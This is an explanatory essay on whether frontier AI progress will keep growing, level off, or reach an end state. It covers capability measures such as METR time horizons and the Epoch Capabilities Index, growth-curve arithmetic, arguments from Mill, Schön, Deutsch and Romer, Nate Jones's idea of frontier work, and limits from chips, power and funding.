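# Will AI progress settle down? Permanent growth, plateau or passage to an end state, and what each asks of people and institutions

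## What it would mean for AI progress to settle

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade, and researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect the improvement to continue for as long as anyone can plan ahead, so workers, firms and governments will have to keep adjusting. Others expect it to settle, but differ on whether the result will be a technical ceiling, a world that machines largely run, or a halt that governments choose. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "settle", because progress could settle in one respect and keep changing in another.

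Capability is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or completed work. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Developers keep some of their best systems for internal use. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says that METR, an independent evaluator, examined test scores at the AI company Anthropic for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. If released models stop improving for a while, the reason may therefore be only that developers have chosen not to release better ones.

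### How researchers measure capability

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a score between 0% and 100%. Each can distinguish between models only over a limited range of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Strong models, similarly, all score close to 100% on an easy benchmark. The score on any single benchmark therefore levels off even if capability keeps rising. Two broader measures are designed to avoid this problem.

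The time horizon expresses capability as a length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the system picks the shell script out of four file names; in an eight-hour one, it rewrites a tool for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. (For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the time themselves.) AI systems then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for each system:

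probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For the systems in the original paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

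METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long a system works alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The person used for comparison is closer to a new hire or freelancer than to an employee who knows the project. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons for mathematics fairly similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

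The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method resembles marking an exam when nobody knows in advance how hard the questions are. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They estimated all of these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a 2023 model and a 2025 model can sit on one scale without ever having taken the same test. Only differences between scores carry meaning. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it sets no maximum.

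Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model does; they assumed one could for simplicity. In their own data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, raises the same objection to any single index of the frontier. Anyone who calls progress "steady" also has to specify the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model line that gains 10 points every year rises in a straight line on the index, while its time horizon quadruples every year.

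### Four things that could settle

The level of capability settles if the best systems stop improving, or nearly stop. This is a plateau, which is what most people picture when they imagine AI progress settling.

The growth rate can settle while the level keeps rising. An economy that grows 2% a year forever is about 7 times larger after a century and about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. It never reaches a final size, but it doubles every 35 years, and a government can plan its pensions and borrowing around that. Computer hardware has behaved in a similar way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year for six decades. During that time, a buyer could have predicted the next year's prices fairly well without knowing how fast computers would eventually become.

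The division of work between people and AI is stable when the share each does stops changing, even if AI keeps improving. That could happen if, for example, customers kept paying for human teachers or nurses however good the alternatives became. Work could also keep moving to machines after AI capability plateaus. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, on recent trends in hardware and software efficiency, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The calculation assumes that the efficiency trends do not flatten, which is a large assumption over ten years. But even a few years of falling costs would let employers automate work that is now too expensive to hand over, even if the best systems did not improve.

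Laws, school curricula, professional standards and job descriptions settle on their own timescale, when people no longer have to keep rewriting them. A law that requires a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis could outlast many generations of AI systems. Courts and schools might also need decades to adapt to a technology that had stopped improving. Rules can also limit AI capability directly, if governments forbid the training of more capable systems and can enforce the ban.

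### Three curves

Most forecasts of AI capability use one of three simple curves, or a mixture of them. In the formulas below, C is capability on the forecaster's chosen scale, C₀ is its starting value and t is time in years.

Logistic: C = K / (1 + (K/C₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Exponential: C = C₀ · e^(rt)

Hyperbolic: C = C₀ / (1 − t/T)

In exponential growth, capability grows at a constant percentage rate. In logistic growth, that rate falls as capability approaches a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to capability, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. People who expect something like hyperbolic growth in AI often argue that better systems could speed up the research that produces the next ones.

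The curves in the table all start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 10.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | – |
| 50 | 9.66 | 148.41 | – |

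After two years the curves are within 3% of each other, and after ten years the logistic and exponential curves are still only about 8% apart. Real measurements of AI are not nearly precise enough to distinguish curves that close. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons for a related reason. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

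The curves would eventually feel quite different to someone who works with the systems, such as a programmer who hands tasks to an AI and checks the results. On the logistic curve, her first years are unsettling because every release takes over something she used to do. In the table's example, the yearly gains peak around year 20 and then shrink. What she knows about the system's weak points then stays true for longer and longer, until somebody can write a manual that lasts. On the exponential curve, the manual always goes out of date, but at a regular pace. If the time horizon doubles every year, one year's release takes it from one hour to two, and the release five years later takes it from 32 hours to 64. Both releases double the horizon, but the later one covers whole projects. On the hyperbolic curve, the doublings come faster and faster. In the table, the first takes five years, the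 second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. At some point a new system would arrive before she had finished learning the old one, and no training course or legislature could keep up.

The infinite end of that curve should not be taken literally, because a curve can describe centuries of growth well and still be no guide to how the growth ends. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of human population and found that it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Time* reported that von Foerster did not believe this himself; he was using the equation to make a point about population growth. The date has now passed, and population did not grow that way. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko has since refitted the data up to 2023 and still finds a hyperbolic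 stretch that began around 1700, but the curve now reaches infinity in 2030.

In finite systems, Genewein and colleagues write, frictions usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI research done by AI. AI progress could therefore accelerate now and plateau later. The ceiling in theory is AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that does best on average across all computable tasks. But no computer can run AIXI, and we can't infer from it when AI progress would plateau or at what practical level.

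### Mill and Schön

The argument over whether progress comes to rest is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill asked what the growth of wealth was tending towards. Economists had long recognised, he wrote, that this growth could not continue forever and would end in a "stationary state" in which capital and population no longer grew. He thought the richest countries would reach that state very soon if invention stopped and they could no longer send capital abroad. They had not reached it because invention and capital exports kept pushing the limit back, so that, in his phrase, "the goal itself flies before us".

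Mill thought the stationary state, which earlier economists had dreaded, would on the whole be an improvement, provided that people limited their numbers and shared property more evenly. He hoped they would choose it "long before necessity compels them to it", which makes him an early advocate of stopping by decision. He wrote that a stationary condition of capital and population "implies no stationary state of human improvement". Even the industrial arts could keep advancing, but inventions would shorten the working day instead of adding to wealth. In the terms used above, the level of wealth settles while technique, culture and working hours continue to change.

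The American philosopher Donald Schön expected the opposite. *Beyond the Stable State* (Schön, 1971), based on his 1970 Reith Lectures for the BBC, held that society and all its institutions were in continuing transformation, and that people could not expect new stable states to last even for their own lifetimes. He thought this was hard to accept because belief in a stable state protects people from uncertainty, and because institutions show "dynamic conservatism", a tendency to fight to remain the same (quoted in *Donald Schon (Schön)*, an article on the education site infed). He wanted people and institutions "to learn about learning", and institutions to become "learning systems" that could transform themselves without intolerable disruption. They would still keep some of their conservatism, since an institution that people belong to has to keep some identity.

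Schön and the organisational theorist Chris Argyris later made the idea more precise. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects errors while keeping its goals, as a thermostat turns the heating on and off. In double-loop learning, it also revises the goals and policies that defined the error. A hospital practises single-loop learning when it retrains its staff for each new AI system, and double-loop learning when it reconsiders which decisions its staff should make at all.

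Schön admitted that the move towards learning systems had no adequate theory behind it. The infed article also cites Stewart Ranson, a writer on the learning society, who objected that Schön's picture of government remained paternalist and left out democratic politics, through which a society decides what its learning is for. More fundamentally, Schön's advice assumes that technical change continues exponentially. If change slowed, an institution built for constant transformation would still have the drawbacks of a flexibility it no longer needed. His premise does not strictly contradict Mill's, because Schön was writing about change within a lifetime and Mill about where progress ultimately ends.

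Four positions in the current dispute apply these older ones to AI. People who expect lasting growth think the frontier will keep moving for as long as anyone can usefully plan, so everyone will have to keep relearning what the systems can do. Others expect a plateau, in which limits on data, computing power, money or ideas make progress level off, and work and law can then catch up. Those who foresee a machine-run end state think progress will continue until AI does nearly all the work and little remains to invent, which is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. Advocates of a halt by decision want governments to stop the frontier from advancing, by law or agreement, before it gets that far.

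## The case that the frontier keeps moving and people must keep relearning it

If AI keeps improving for as long as anyone can plan ahead, whatever workers learn about it will go out of date, and they will have to keep relearning it. Nate B. Jones, who publishes videos and a newsletter on AI for business readers, has built a theory of work on this idea. In *20 People. $100M Revenue*, Jones (2026) pictures AI as an expanding bubble. The inside contains everything that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can do reliably, and the outside contains everything that still requires a person. Jones places the most valuable human work on the surface, where somebody decides what to hand over, how to check the result and when to step in.

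Each new model expands the bubble of what agents can do, and tasks that were on the surface move inside. People who don't notice keep doing work that agents now do better, or checking for mistakes that agents no longer make. But a bigger bubble also has a bigger surface, so Jones expects the work there, which he calls "frontier operations", to grow. In *Executive Briefing*, published in Nate's Newsletter, he contrasts it with literacy, numeracy and coding, which people could learn once, because the skill of working on a moving surface "has no fixed destination".

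### Five practices

Jones divides frontier operations into five practices, which a skilled person does at the same time, as a driver steers while watching the speed and the road.

Boundary sensing is an up-to-date feel for what agents can do in one's own field. *20 People. $100M Revenue* gives the example of a product manager who has an agent write a competitor analysis. She leaves the market sizing and feature comparison to the agent but writes the stakeholder section herself, because the agent has no information about the politics among the company's executives. A quarter earlier, she did at least half of the feature comparison by hand.

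Seam design means dividing a project so that people can check the work as it passes between them and the agents. In Jones's consulting example, an agent does the research, a consultant draws the conclusions, an agent drafts the slides and the consultant presents them. The research arrives as a list of facts with sources, which the consultant can spot-check in minutes, whereas six months earlier someone had to verify every figure.

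Failure model maintenance means keeping track of how agents currently fail on each type of task. A company lawyer may know that an agent scans standard clauses reliably but misses how a liability cap in section 7 interacts with an exception in an exhibit, so she checks those cross-references instead of rereading the whole contract.

Capability forecasting means predicting what AI will be able to do in 6 to 12 months. In early 2025, coding agents could work for about 30 minutes without help. A developer who expected them to work unaided for longer could start practising how to specify and review code, and spend less time writing it.

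Leverage calibration means deciding where human attention should go. A person who divided an eight-hour day equally among 100 streams of agent output would have less than five minutes for each. Jones describes a head of customer success who skips routine password resets but reads every ticket in which the agent used tools that can change a customer's account.

Jones bases these claims on practice rather than controlled study. He points to companies such as Cursor and Lovable, which earn large revenues with small teams, and attributes their success to skill at the boundary. They may also have had good products or good timing, and his argument leaves out small teams that worked the same way and failed. He also reports that 90% of companies invest in AI while fewer than 40% see a meaningful effect on profits. A shortage of frontier operators could explain that, but so could slow procurement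 or tools that don't suit the work. It would take experiments to show whether people can learn the five practices and whether learning them helps.

Jones also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile: that the skill expires roughly every quarter, and that a person who starts six months early keeps pulling further ahead. If knowledge from August is out of date by February, a newcomer who spends February testing the current model has missed very little. Only the habit of testing could build up over time. Earlier skills also required more relearning than he suggests, since tax accountants have always had to relearn the rules when governments change them. The pace, however, would be new. Jones's example is Claude Opus 4.5, which could not reliably find information deep in a long document. Three months later, Opus 4.6 scored 93% on a retrieval test with texts of 256,000 tokens, very roughly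 190,000 words.

### Why progress might have no end

Jones assumes the bubble will keep expanding. Some older arguments about technology and knowledge support different parts of this claim.

A single technology usually follows an S-curve, levelling off as its design approaches a limit. Overall progress continues if another technology takes over in time, as when computing moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer recalls paying $1,000 for a million transistors of computer memory in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005. AI could therefore keep progressing even if one method of building it reached a plateau.

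Whether a series of S-curves adds up to steady growth depends on how much higher each one reaches than the last. Suppose a new method arrives every five years. If each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, capability grows by about 58% a year for as long as new methods keep coming. If each raises the ceiling only by the same fixed amount, capability still rises, but its percentage growth falls towards zero. The American economy has been closer to the first pattern. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) shows income per person growing at 2.0% a year from 1880 to 2020, a sixteenfold rise, although railways, electric power and cars all matured along the way. At 2% a year, however, many people could train once and work for decades. Growth would have to be much faster for people to need to relearn their jobs every quarter.

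The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress need not end in either catastrophe or completion. It "has no necessary end", he writes in a passage quoted in Maria Popova's review *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His reason, also quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, is that every physical transformation is either impossible under the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.

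In his interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised two objections to Deutsch's argument. First, the part of the universe people can ever reach may hold a finite amount of matter, which would limit computation and perhaps economic value. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, and that even under such a limit, people would still choose what to fill the available space with. Second, Patel said that research productivity and economic growth had slowed over the past 50 years, as though people had already made the easy discoveries. Deutsch blamed mistakes in academic culture, which he thought people could undo, but he conceded that unlimited room for progress does not guarantee that "we won't start declining tomorrow". His argument removes one reason to expect progress to end, but it has no bearing on how fast AI will improve in the 2030s.

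Romer tries to show how much is left to find by comparing ideas to recipes. He counts the mixtures that chemists could make from four of about a hundred elements, in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, and gets 330 billion. Testing them all at a thousand a day would take nearly a million years. But he counts each mixture 24 times, once for every order in which its four elements can be listed. The correct figure is about 13.5 billion, which would take some 37,000 years to test. That still leaves a great deal to find, especially since he leaves out temperature, pressure and every mixture of more than four elements.

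New ideas also become ingredients for further ones. In a worked example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, there are 149 ideas in the next round and 210 in the one after. Two more rounds give about 320 and then 600, and growth soon speeds up without limit. Real economies haven't done that, presumably because good combinations get harder to find. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows how the two effects can balance. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations, but if very good ones are exponentially rare, the best result found rises only with the logarithm of the number tried, and so in proportion to the number of ingredients. Growth at a constant percentage rate then requires the stock of ingredients to grow at a constant percentage rate too, so people or machines have to keep supplying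 new ones.

Recent AI progress has brought new kinds of ability as well as improvements in old ones. Michael Dickens, in Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), observes that in 2021 AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic and was only beginning to write short pieces of working code. By August 2026 it was writing code on its own and settling century-old conjectures in mathematics. He thinks the simplest extrapolation is that AI will soon learn to do things it is now bad at. He is therefore sceptical of long projects that give AI the work it does well today and leave the rest to people, because AI may learn to do the rest before the project ends. For the same reason, he doubts the advice to leave software for a trade, and would not be surprised if robots outperformed the best human electricians by 2029.

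This supports Jones's advice to keep relearning where the boundary is, but it is much less clear that it supports his confidence that people will always have work there.

### What happened at Every

The strongest testimony for that confidence comes from Every, a media and software company of almost 30 people that has automated as much of its own work as it can. In his essay *After Automation* (2026), its chief executive, Dan Shipper, reports that his staff have more to do than ever. Every's engineers no longer write code by hand. For several weeks before the essay appeared, AI had answered 95% of Shipper's work email, though he still reviewed it. In one week in May, an agent called Fin took part in 65% of 202 customer support conversations and closed 81 of them without a human.

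Some of the extra work was maintenance. At first, the company Every gave each employee a personal agent, but the agents went out of date when their owners lost interest, and the company went back to agents shared by a team or the whole firm. It has a team of engineers to maintain them. One of its systems for making slide presentations needs 24 sets of instructions and 18 scripts, and each presentation costs $62 in computing.

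Shipper's larger argument is economic. AI models learn from work people have already done, which makes the expertise in that work cheap. Many more people then use it. Marketers make their own images, and customer service staff propose changes to software. Because they all use the same few models, the results look alike, and customers start to want something that fits their own situation. Only an expert who understands that situation as it is now can supply it, because the models have learned only from the past. Shipper cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent project that had received 44,469 proposed code changes by mid-May 2026. Kubernetes, one of the world's most popular open-source projects, received 5,200 in all of 2022.

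Those numbers show that AI makes it easy to propose changes, but not that people will do the reviewing. The argument also depends heavily on its last step, but a model with access to a company's messages, customers and code can learn a good deal about the present. Shipper accepts that a model can take on a person's perspective once someone has prompted it, but not before. He limits his claim that AI creates more work to expert knowledge work. And Every sells AI courses and software, so its staff may have more to do than people at an ordinary firm where agents do most of the work.

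He expects people to answer that the models will catch up, and replies that every test happens inside a frame. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the AI plays an auditor. But a person has already chosen the confidence level, the tolerable error and the entities that need special attention. When models master one frame, people draw a harder one. Every's own benchmark asks a model to rewrite a badly built piece of software from first principles. GPT-5.5 had scored 62 out of 100, and Shipper guessed that models would reach the 80s or 90s within a year. It took 19 days. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 91, between the 89 and 96 of two human engineers who had themselves used AI. (Every published a single run per model, with different follow-up instructions for each.)

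Framing a test differently does bring scores down again. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* describes another test of senior-level programming, on which the best models, including Fable 5, failed more than 65% of the time. But models go on to master the new tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built to expose what AI still lacked.

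Shipper compares this to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never overtakes a tortoise because it has always moved on by the time he reaches its last position. In an actual race, he does overtake it. If the tortoise starts 50 yards ahead and Achilles runs ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to 5 yards, then half a yard, and he draws level after about 55.6 yards. So the fact that people can always draw another frame doesn't show that they stay ahead. Shipper drops the comparison at the end of the essay, where he says that AI isn't racing anyone, because it has no aims until a person gives it one.

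### The arithmetic of the bubble

Jones is right about the geometry of a sphere, whose surface grows with the square of the radius, but its volume grows with the cube. Doubling the radius makes the surface 4 times as large and the volume 8 times as large. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its starting value.

| Radius | Volume (work AI does) | Surface (boundary work) | Surface ÷ volume |
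|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Suppose people on the boundary and agents inside it each start with half of the combined work. When the radius has grown tenfold, there is 100 times as much boundary work, but its share has fallen to about 9%. This could still be good for workers, because a hundredfold rise would be far more than the existing workforce could do, and work tends to pay well when workers are scarce. But the transition could be rough. Nate Jones warned mid-career readers in the headline of a May 2026 post that 55–75% of their week was "on thin ice".

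The result also depends on the shape of the space, which Jones never argues for. If tasks differed only in length, as they do on the time-horizon scale, the boundary would be a single point however far AI advanced. In ten dimensions, multiplying the volume by 8 would multiply the surface by about 6.5, so boundary work would almost keep pace with automation. Dickens's observation that AI gains new kinds of ability suggests many dimensions, which supports Jones's argument.

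It also matters whether the tasks ever run out. If all possible tasks fill a cubic room and the bubble grows from its centre, the bubble's surface is largest when it touches the walls and fills 52% of the room. After that, only the parts of the surface that face the corners still separate AI's tasks from people's. When the bubble fills about 96% of the room, this boundary is a quarter of its peak size, and when the bubble reaches the corners, no boundary is left. The boundary can last only if the room keeps growing too. Deutsch and Romer give some reason to think it would, if new knowledge keeps creating new problems to work on. Economists who study automation similarly ask whether new human tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

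### Whether AI could do the boundary work

An endless supply of boundary work would help people only if AI didn't do that work too. Jones says it can't, because frontier operations happen at the surface of the bubble by definition. But that definition only places whatever still requires a person on the surface or outside it, and leaves open how much that is. If agents become reliable at deciding what to delegate and how to check it, those decisions will have moved inside the bubble like any other task.

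Some of these skills have already been automated or are no longer needed. In *The Bubble Is Expanding. Most People Are Standing Inside It*, the developer Jason Brashear, who runs a system of 18 agents, agrees with Jones that nobody can automate the practice. Yet his software automatically sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it, which is a simple form of leverage calibration. In Every's benchmark, GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Claude Opus 4.7 had written, an automated "babysitter" prompted some models to continue when they stopped, and AI graders scored at least one of the runs. Dickens gives the example of "LLM whisperers", who in 2023 worked hard to learn special ways to get better results from language models. Within a couple of years, the models understood ordinary requests well enough to make that boundary skill nearly worthless.

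For now, experience supports Shipper. Every's *Vibe Check*, its review of Fable 5, concludes that the main limit on the model is how well its user frames the assignment and reviews the result. Deutsch makes a similar distinction between people and current systems in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, where he describes human thinking as mainly a matter of choosing motivations, not of turning prompts into output. But he also told Patel that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he defines it, would be capable of every kind of human thinking. On that view, no part of frontier operations belongs to people permanently. Dickens expects AGI before long, unless progress hits a natural limit or people deliberately stop it, and he thinks it will do anything a person can do, and do it better.

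Shipper answers that companies build AI to serve human purposes, so a person will always be needed to choose the goal. That may well be true as long as companies keep building AI that way, but it doesn't guarantee a role for most of the people who now work, because one person can set goals for a thousand agents. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, an investment newsletter's reply to Shipper, adds that people could remain involved but be paid less for it. More people may become able to review AI's work than there are jobs reviewing it, especially since each new model trains on the reviewing and framing that people do.

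The case for endless relearning therefore depends on AI capability growing fast enough to make skills obsolete within a career, and on work at the frontier continuing to require large numbers of people. If capability stops growing or grows too slowly, workers can eventually learn where the frontier is and stop relearning it. The frontier could also keep moving while few people are needed there, in which case most workers would have no reason to keep up with it. Growth in capability makes this second outcome more likely, because the more kinds of ability AI gains, the more likely it is to be able to do the frontier work itself.

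## The case that progress will level off

The best-known critics of AI forecasts do not all predict a plateau. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society slowly however good it becomes. Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will become reliable, and Nicholas Carlini has described how funding for AI development could run out.

### What the critics expect

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that AI is a "normal" technology, one that can be as important as electricity or the internet but transforms the economy over decades and stays under people's control. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each happen at their own speed. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and people spend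 more and more of their working time controlling it, which sounds much like Nate Jones's frontier operations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology doesn't require capability to stop rising, and they write that they are not claiming it will. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) even warns that readers who warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think technology is easier to forecast than its social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 description of AI in 2026, which got the technology largely right and the social effects largely wrong.

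Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essays apply the argument to particular kinds of work. *At a glance*, a list of their writing, includes one from June on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on two case studies in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself, could overturn the framework. Even then, he doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk that same month, he said this is because too many things have to go right before a more capable model leads to a useful change in the economy.

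In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets 90% of cases right is hard to use if nobody can tell which 10% it will get wrong.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, makes more of this gap. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon graph reached about 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos model, and a wave of alarm followed on social media. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the graph requires success only half the time, and that nobody has curves for 95% or 99%. METR's formula gives a rough idea of them. Suppose the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the middle of the range in METR's original paper. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then have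 a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. (Few data support that end of the curve, so the last figure could easily be off by a factor of two.)

On the same formula, low reliability only delays progress. If the curve keeps its steepness, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does, and would reach 16 hours after about eight more doublings. So Marcus also has to argue that the doublings will stop. He calls the assumption that they will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but at that rate it would weigh a trillion pounds before its thirteenth birthday. He suggests that AI may run short of energy or chips, and that methods which work in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may fail in messier fields. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code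 interpreters, and doubts that larger models alone would have produced it.

Carlini (2025), a researcher who studies the security of language models, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that a plateau would not surprise him. He thought it equally possible that models would outdo experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years. He compared a plateau to what happened at NASA. The agency's share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and by 1969 it had landed people on the moon. But its share then halved within about five years and never recovered, and when Carlini wrote, nobody had been back since 1972. He thought language models were also advancing by brute force. GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars to train in 2019, and the largest models five years later cost tens of millions. If investors lost patience, models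 would still get cheaper and faster, but it might be a long time before anyone found out how capable they could have become.

### Walls that have not appeared

Some earlier predictions of a limit have failed. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had plateaued. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* answered that developers were still making gains in other ways, by training models further on chosen tasks and letting them reason for longer before answering. That forecast proved better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of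 harder tasks.

Carlini said in advance that a plateau would look more likely if more models were like GPT-4.5, which improved only slightly on GPT-4, if further training brought little benefit, and perhaps if funding dried up within a year or two. Instead, models kept improving and funding kept growing. In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Marcus's guess about the older model may have been right, but scores have since risen above the low levels he found reassuring.

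Narayanan and Kapoor were more careful. They subtitled a 2024 essay "Scaling will run out. The question is when." It hasn't run out yet, but that doesn't refute their prediction, because they didn't give a date.

These misses don't show that no limit exists. Carlini still expected something to stop exponential growth, although he had "no earthly idea" what. He observed that physics rules out a tower that reaches the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. The case for a plateau is easier to make from the resources that AI development uses up.

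### Chips and power

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects public estimates of how fast those resources have grown. Training compute, the computing power used to train a notable model, has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

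The largest training runs have therefore been growing faster than the supply of chips, which is possible only if they take a growing share of it. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. A developer could shift all of its research compute to final runs and keep training compute growing 4.5 times a year for about seven years while its chips grew 3.3 times a year. But by the end it would have no compute left for the experiments it uses to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could usefully keep training compute growing faster than their chips for one or two years.

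Epoch AI also expects larger clusters of chips to take longer to plan and build. It assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing stock adds a year to the lead time, which moves the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A stock that grows 3.3 times a year takes just under two years to increase tenfold. If it took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.2 times a year.

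Electricity supply could delay AI progress. AI's power use grows more slowly than its computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. But it still requires new power plants, and the firms that equip them are cautious about expanding. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how GE and Siemens expanded their gas turbine factories in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to rise sharply. Demand then collapsed, and the spare capacity almost bankrupted some manufacturers. At normal profit margins, new factories for such equipment make sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. AI companies could offer to cover the suppliers' losses, and they might well be able to afford it, since chips make up 60–70% of their data-centre spending. If they do, power is more likely to delay growth by a few years than to end it.

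### Money

Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, estimated that training a single frontier model cost $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024, an average rise of almost sixfold a year. It thought the world's AI hardware could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Spending has grown much faster than that. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, The Next Web (October 2026) reported that commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together passed $3 trillion, although the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they spend more than their businesses bring in.

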